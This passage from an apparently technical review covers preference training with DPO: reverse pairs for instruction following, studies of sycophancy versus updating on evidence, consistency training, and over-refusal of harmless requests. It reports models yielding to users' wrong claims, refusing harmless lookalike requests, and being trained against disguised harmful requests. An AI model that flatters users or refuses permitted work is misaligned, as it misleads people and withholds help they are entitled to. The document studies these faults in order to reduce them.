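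Most reverse pairs concern format or required words, but some involve the content. One prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock and required an answer in Ukrainian that followed several formatting rules. Qwen wrote instead that Russia is the largest country by area. The reverse pair uses a new prompt that asks for the largest country by area, in the format Qwen had used. The answer about Russia is now the chosen response, and the answer about the clock, which was correct for the original prompt, is the rejected one.

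To check the labels, three people judged each of 200 held-out examples without knowing which response was the near miss. The majority agreed with the reversed preference for 99% of them.

The reverse pairs block a shortcut, much as "chestnut grass" does. Let $a$ now stand for how strongly the model favours a response that fits its prompt, and $e$ for a general penalty on three bullet points. An ordinary pair has a scaled margin of $a+e$ and its reverse pair has $a-e$, so a larger $e$ raises the first margin and lowers the second, and only a larger $a$ raises both.

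Only 282 reverse pairs can hold back 1,443 ordinary ones because DPO gives less weight to pairs it has already separated.

### Testing what the reverse pairs contribute

The share of near misses ranked correctly under their own prompts rose from 6.8% to 62.3% when the 282 reverse pairs were included. Wang and colleagues compared this with three other ways of adding 282 pairs. In one, they repeated ordinary pairs. In another, they kept the reverse pairs but shuffled their new prompts, so that prompts and responses no longer matched.

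The third was a mechanical reversal, based on *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025). That method replaces each requirement a response fails with its opposite, so that the response meets every requirement. For example, a limit of fewer than 200 words becomes a requirement of at least 200. The table shows the results in per cent, with a dash where there is no figure.

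| Pairs added to the 1,443 | Correct ranking, original prompt | Correct ranking, new prompt | IFBench | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 6.8 | 34.39 | 66.14 |
| Repeated ordinary pairs | 99.3 | 6.8 | – | – |
| Reverse pairs, prompts shuffled | – | – | 33.16 | 68.32 |
| Mechanical reversals | 95.9 | 32.9 | 32.61 | 69.26 |
| BPS reverse pairs | 100.0 | 62.3 | 35.46 | 70.48 |

The repeated pairs rule out extra data alone as the cause of the change. Mechanical reversals helped much less than BPS pairs and slightly weakened the original ranking, likely because an opposite requirement, such as "not two bullet points", fits many responses and gives little information about the one in the pair.

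The results for later conversation turns are less favourable to the method. In the third turn, shuffled prompts recovered half of the difference between ordinary training and BPS, and mechanical reversals recovered about 70%. Much of that benefit therefore doesn't depend on a well-matched prompt and may come from anything that stops training from lowering the probability of near misses so much. Matching mattered more on IFBench, where both substitutes scored below the untrained model.

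Too many reverse pairs did harm. Wang and colleagues varied the number of reverse pairs for each ordinary pair.

| Reverse pairs per ordinary pair | IFBench | Conversation, all turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.39 | 76.38 |
| 0.10 | 35.33 | 78.61 |
| 0.195 | 35.46 | 79.19 |
| 0.30 | 32.82 | 78.44 |

At a ratio of 0.30, the IFBench score was lower than with no reverse pairs. This ratio needs about 433 reverse pairs, but the main dataset had only 282 that passed the checks. The additional pairs may have been weaker, so the drop may reflect their quality as well as their number.

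### How far the repair went

Reverse pairs raised the average margin under the new prompts from −0.349 to only 0.011 per token. The new margin is close to the reference model's own preference, so the reverse pairs mostly undid the damage from ordinary training and taught the model little about when a near miss is right. The results were almost the same on a second set of test prompts, which a different model (Kimi K2.6) wrote and checked. Correct rankings rose from 9.3% to 61.6%, and the final margin was −0.005.

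The ranking result was stable over three training runs, but the gains in written responses are less certain. On IFEval, another test of following instructions, BPS led ordinary training by 2.9 points in the main comparison but by only 1.0 point on average over three runs. Stopping ordinary training after 60 steps instead of 100 raised its IFBench score to 36.22, above BPS's 35.46, although it still fell behind in later conversation turns.

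Most of the evidence comes from one small model, though shorter tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also favoured BPS. In a separate experiment on software function calls, the near misses contained a wrong value, such as one that would suit a different request. With ordinary training, the model ranked 75.9% of these calls correctly under the prompts that suited them, compared with 82.4% with BPS. Over-correction was therefore much milder in this experiment, so developers should measure it before trying to fix it.

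### Choosing counterexample pairs

Both studies support the same rule for building counterexample pairs. For each feature that the rejected responses share, a developer should look for a situation where that feature is right, then pair a chosen response that has the feature with a rejected response that is wrong in that situation. The model then has to use the prompt or the picture to tell which response is right.

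When the photograph contains a frisbee and the chosen caption mentions it, "A dog lies on the grass" is a weak rejected caption because it is still true. The developer can fix this by changing the request to "Describe the picture and name every toy in it", which makes the shorter caption clearly inadequate. Balanced sycophancy data similarly includes cases in which the user is right to object.

Counterexamples should cover each kind of change in the negatives, since fixing how CLIP handled synonyms did little for how it handled word order. The studies do not suggest a single best ratio. Kamath and colleagues used one true alteration for every false one, while BPS worked best with about one reverse pair for every five ordinary pairs. A developer can start with a small share of counterexamples and increase it only while results improve on held-out tests of both the failure and the correct behaviour.

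Some failures should have no reverse pair. Wang and colleagues excluded factual, mathematical and logical errors, invented content, unsafe or incoherent text, and answers that left out part of the task. "17 × 24 = 418" is false whatever the user asks, so pairing it with a prompt for a wrong answer would only reward the error. Similarly, if a caption mentions a frisbee that isn't in the photograph, the prompt should not be rewritten to make the invention acceptable. A reverse pair can instead use a photograph that does contain a frisbee, because the caption is then true.

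Unsafe answers need the same care. Instructions for an attack are still a bad response when another user asks for them more directly. A developer can, however, protect a harmless answer that looks similar by making it the chosen response to a harmless request. Under these rules, most failures appear only as rejected responses. In the BPS data, 282 of the 2,428 near misses, about 12%, led to a reverse pair.

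## Over-correction in sycophancy and refusal training

Some responses are right in one situation and wrong in another that looks similar. A model should not drop a correct answer because the user objects, but it should drop a wrong answer after reading a reliable source. It should also refuse a harmful request but not a harmless one, though the two may share most of their words. Preference pairs that show only one of the two situations can leave a model too stubborn or too quick to refuse.

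### Yielding and updating

Sycophancy is yielding to a user without good reason, for example by agreeing with a false belief. The opposite fault is refusing to update, or keeping a wrong answer despite good evidence against it.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both in two-turn conversations. The model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user applies pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a short reference note that supports the right one. For example, a model that doesn't know what Magdeburg is the capital of gets a note about the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. This gives two rates:

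$$\text{yielding}=\frac{\text{right answers dropped under pressure}}{\text{right first answers}},\qquad \text{updating}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

The researchers also tested updating by presenting the same note as the user's opinion. The table shows the percentage rates before any new training, averaged over four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about little-known subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics).

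| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers when given no evidence more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3 was much better at distinguishing pressure from evidence.

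### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on three sets of pairs. The preferred response keeps a right answer in the anti-pressure pairs and corrects a wrong one in the updating pairs, and the joint set combines both types. The next table shows the changes for Llama-3.1 in percentage points. Less yielding and more updating are improvements.

| Dataset | Anti-pressure: yielding | Updating, note | Updating, opinion | Joint: yielding | Updating, note | Updating, opinion |
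|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training reduced updating more than it increased resistance to pressure. On PopQA, the model improved on all three measures. The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. An EX-FEVER answer is either "true" or "false", so yielding and updating both mean switching to the other word, and training against yielding easily affects updating too. A PopQA answer is a name, which the model can often copy from the note.

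Across the four models and four datasets, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but updating got worse in nine of those 12. Training on updating pairs alone improved updating in 13 cases, but yielding rose in seven of them. Some of these trade-offs were mild, because a fall in either updating rate was enough to count as one. For instance, Llama-3.2 counts as a trade-off on PopQA, although its updating rate rose by 5.0 points with a reference note and fell by only 1.2 points with the user's opinion.

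Joint training helped but did not remove the problem. All three measures improved in nine of the 16 cases, and results were mixed in the other seven.

Qwen3 was the clearest failure, yielding more on all four datasets after anti-pressure training, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The rejected responses seem to have caused this, because supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reduced its yielding on three of the four datasets, by 0.3 to 6.8 points.

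This may be because the training pairs appear to come from questions on which the model already resisted pressure. Qwen3's published rates imply that it had already kept its right answer under pressure on about 1,003 of the questions used to build the pairs, and its anti-pressure set contains 1,006 pairs. The other three models' counts match to within one pair. If so, Qwen3 rarely gave in on those questions, which would make giving in an easy negative. Lowering the probability of an unlikely response can have odd side effects. Pairs built from questions on which the model did give in would be a better test of targeted negatives.

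However, the rejected responses do not create the trade-off. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reduced yielding in 13 cases and worsened updating in nine of those.

Ma and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models by estimating how much each component contributed when pressure or evidence shifted the model between the right answer and a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most important for yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most important for updating on evidence, depending on the model. The average shifts in the models' internal states under pressure and evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets.

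This fits the trade-off but doesn't prove that the two behaviours are inseparable. Both measurements compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none, so some of the shared components may simply process any follow-up. Removing the overlap between the two directions before adjusting the models' internal states also helped a little, with 10 of 36 settings improving updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

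### When a user's suggestion is a reason to update

An earlier test found severe over-correction with a weaker prompt. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these correct suggestions.

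A low acceptance rate can reflect reasonable doubt about the user, so it is not clear that the models should have accepted more suggestions. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggestion 10%. If unsure users name the right answer five times as often as any particular wrong one, the suggestion's weight rises from 10 to 50, which is still below 60, and the model should keep its answer. If the suggestion comes instead from a reference note that is 50 times as likely to support the right answer as a particular wrong one, its weight rises to 500, and a model that ignores the note is clearly at fault.

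A more useful comparison includes both how often the model accepts correct suggestions and how accurate it is when the user is wrong. The table shows both for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages. The columns use different questions, so only values in the same column can be meaningfully compared.

| Method | Accepts a right suggestion | Correct despite a user's error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | 73.3 | 7.5 |
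| Fine-tuning on disagreement | 46.7 | 21.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers (GRPO) | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| SMART | 79.6 | 50.3 |

The model that was only prompted to reason step by step followed the user whether the user was right or wrong. Fine-tuning on disagreement made the model more independent in both cases, so it resisted more wrong claims but also accepted fewer right ones. SMART, Beigi and colleagues' own method, did best on both measures. It searches for chains of reasoning and rewards each step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. The comparison omits the untreated model's rate of accepting right claims, so exactly how much fine-tuning lowered that rate is unknown. But SMART's results suggest that a model can learn to resist wrong claims without accepting fewer right ones.

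### Balanced opinion pairs

If every user in the training data is wrong, a model can succeed by always disagreeing. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used balanced preference pairs to prevent this. Each of 500 trivia questions produced two pairs with the same wording, in which the user states a belief and asks whether it is correct. When the belief is wrong, the chosen response disagrees and gives the right answer, while the rejected one agrees. When the belief is right, the chosen response agrees and the rejected one disagrees. The two pairs work like the reverse pairs in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, because a general preference for disagreement helps with one and hurts with the other.

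After DPO on the 1,000 pairs, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% for Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% for Gemma-2-2B. A model that always disagreed would score 0%, so testing whether the balance worked requires separately measuring how often the model still agrees with users who are right.

Balancing the opinions also leaves out the situation that Ma and colleagues tested. A model that has learned the capital of Australia can answer both of Pandey's pairs correctly from memory while ignoring the user's opinion, and neither pair requires it to change its answer. A fuller dataset would cover at least five situations.

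| Model's first answer | What the user offers | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A wrong opinion | Keep the answer |
| Right | A right opinion | Agree |
| Wrong | A right opinion | Depends on how reliable the user is |
| Wrong | Sound evidence | Change the answer |
| Right | False evidence | Keep the answer |

Pandey's pairs cover the first two rows when the model can already answer correctly. Ma and colleagues' joint set covers the first and fourth. Their reference notes always support the right answer, so a model that followed every note would get a perfect updating score. Training on such notes could therefore make a model more likely to follow a false one.

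Pandey also found that, in 12 open models, many of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that respond most to false statements also respond most to a user's false belief. Switching off 13 such heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. The model had therefore often detected the error before agreeing with it. Preference pairs can strengthen the link between this error signal and the response, but the signal helps little when the model's own belief is wrong.

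### Consistency training

Another approach, consistency training, does not require deciding which opinions are right. It trains a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on sycophancy. Both start with a plain multiple-choice question and a copy in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer.

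In the output version, the model answers the plain question and is then trained to give the same answer to the copy. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, so it needs no rejected response. The activation version trains the model's internal states on the copy to match those on the plain question, over the words that both prompts end with, and doesn't train on responses.

The researchers also tried DPO, using the model's answer to the plain question as the chosen response and its answer to the copy as the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

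| Model | Before | DPO | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic. As with Qwen3, the training harmed a model that already resisted well. If Gemini usually gave the same answer to both prompts, the chosen and rejected answers in many of its pairs would have been nearly identical. That could explain the result, though the experiment doesn't confirm it.

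Training on the model's own answers also helped preserve its accuracy. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 90.3% to 66.4%. Output consistency, which uses Gemini's own answers, lowered it only to 89.1%.

The weakness of consistency training is its assumption that the cue is irrelevant. A model trained to ignore a user's unsupported preference for answer B might also ignore a document that gives it good reason to choose B. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to ignore too much, but their sycophancy test can't detect this because it contains only wrong suggestions. Consistency training is therefore safest for cues that should never affect the answer, and a developer who uses it should also test whether the model still changes its answer when given good evidence.

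### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Safety training produces a similar fault called over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A standard example is refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal through gradients. When a model trains on a refusal $y$ to a harmful request $x$, the log-probability of the same refusal to another request $x'$ changes by roughly

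$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the two gradients point the same way, training the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

Suppose training adds 6 to the log-odds of refusing a harmful request, which raises the probability of refusal from 2% to 89%. If a harmless request also starts at 2% and its log-odds rise 70% as much, its probability of refusal rises to 58%. If its log-odds rise only 30% as much, the probability rises to 11%.

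Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones that resembled them. The gradients for the two kinds of request stayed highly similar throughout training, so this fine-tuning did little to help the models tell them apart. Early in training, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10%.

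DPO can cause the same problem. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmful requests that it refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. Their data contained no harmless requests that resembled these. The table shows results in per cent on one test of disguised harmful requests and two small tests of harmless requests, which have 86 and 105 prompts.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak |
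|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| Output consistency | 2.9 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Activation consistency | 52.2 | 18.6 | 4.8 |

DPO and output consistency training both almost eliminated harmful answers, but they also made the model refuse harmless requests in WildJailbreak, about a third of them after DPO and a quarter after output consistency training. Output consistency training uses no rejected response, so leaving that response out does not prevent over-refusal. The harmless requests in these tests look dangerous, so the model would refuse less often in everyday use. The researchers expect that adding similar harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal.

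### Prompts near the boundary

The harmless requests most useful for reducing over-refusal are those the model nearly mistakes for harmful ones. Most harmless requests with alarming words are easier for the model to recognize as harmless. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones in seven languages. LLaMA2-7B refused only 6% of the English rewrites, so most of them would teach it little about when not to refuse.

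RASS uses a model's internal states to find harmless requests near its refusal boundary. It computes the average direction from harmful requests to harmless requests that several models wrongly refuse. It then selects rewritten requests that have moved from their harmful originals in that direction. LLaMA2-7B refused 61% of the selected English requests, while DeepSeek-R1-8B refused only 2%, so a request near the boundary for one model may be easy for another.

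The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused after DPO on selected requests and after DPO on random requests from the same pool.

| Model and test | Before | Random requests | Selected requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, MORBench | 32.6 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| LLaMA2, OR-Bench | 76.5 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

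Selection roughly doubled the improvement, which supports targeting. But the improvement was at most 2.8 points, and LLaMA2 still refused nearly three quarters of the harmless requests on OR-Bench. These figures cover only harmless requests, so they don't show whether the models became more willing to answer harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues got larger gains by changing the model's internal states before teaching it to refuse. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to train a middle layer to represent the two groups differently. Ordinary safety fine-tuning follows. They compared this method with adding the same kind of harmless requests directly to the fine-tuning data.

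| Model | Training | Harmless refused, OR-Bench | Harmless refused, PHTest | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety fine-tuning | 66 | 20 | 95 |
| | With lookalikes added | 47 | 17 | 95 |
| | After contrastive refinement | 29 | 9 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety fine-tuning | 41 | 15 | 93 |
| | With lookalikes added | 41 | 15 | 91 |
| | After contrastive refinement | 15 | 10 | 91 |

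Adding lookalikes helped Qwen on these two tests but had no effect on Llama. Contrastive refinement reduced needless refusals for both, with little change in safety. But it also used 500 harmful requests that the other versions did not use, so the extra data may explain some of the difference. The method also lowered Llama's score on a test of elementary science from 45% to 39%. The tests detect refusals by their wording, so they would count an evasive answer without a refusal phrase as help.

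Training on paired boundary data is a natural next step for DPO. Lu and colleagues' examples include a harmless question about eliminating jobs at a company and a threatening one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. A refusal would be the chosen response to the threatening question and a helpful answer the rejected one, with the labels reversed for the question about jobs. RASS already supplies the requests for such pairs, because each of its harmless requests is a rewritten harmful one.

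### Why balanced data may not be enough

In both sycophancy and refusal training, the model has to respond differently to two situations that it represents in much the same way. Balanced data pushes the response in opposite directions, but the pushes partly cancel. Let $s$ be the share of a push on one situation that carries over to the other. If training pushes refusal up by 1 on the harmful request and down by $c$ on the harmless one, the changes are

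$$\text{harmful: } 1-cs,\qquad \text{harmless: } s-c,\qquad \text{difference: } (1+c)(1-s)$$

With only harmful requests ($c=0$) and $s$ at 0.9, refusal rises by 1 on the harmful request and by 0.9 on the harmless one. With equal pushes ($c=1$), refusal rises by only 0.1 on the harmful request and falls by 0.1 on the harmless one. Both changes are in the right direction but small. If $s$ were 0.3, each would be 0.7, seven times as large. This simplified calculation covers a single step, but it shows why adding a few counterexamples may achieve little and why first separating the two situations inside the model can help.

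If balanced training fails because the model cannot yet fit both sides of its training data, the model may need more training or a better way to tell the situations apart. If it fits the training data but fails on new cases, it has probably learned a cue specific to those examples, such as the phrase "reference note", and needs more varied pairs.

The number of preference pairs targeting each error should reflect how much harm that error does. A developer might accept several needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer, but would have less reason to accept a model that ignores a correct medical reference to resist a mistaken user.
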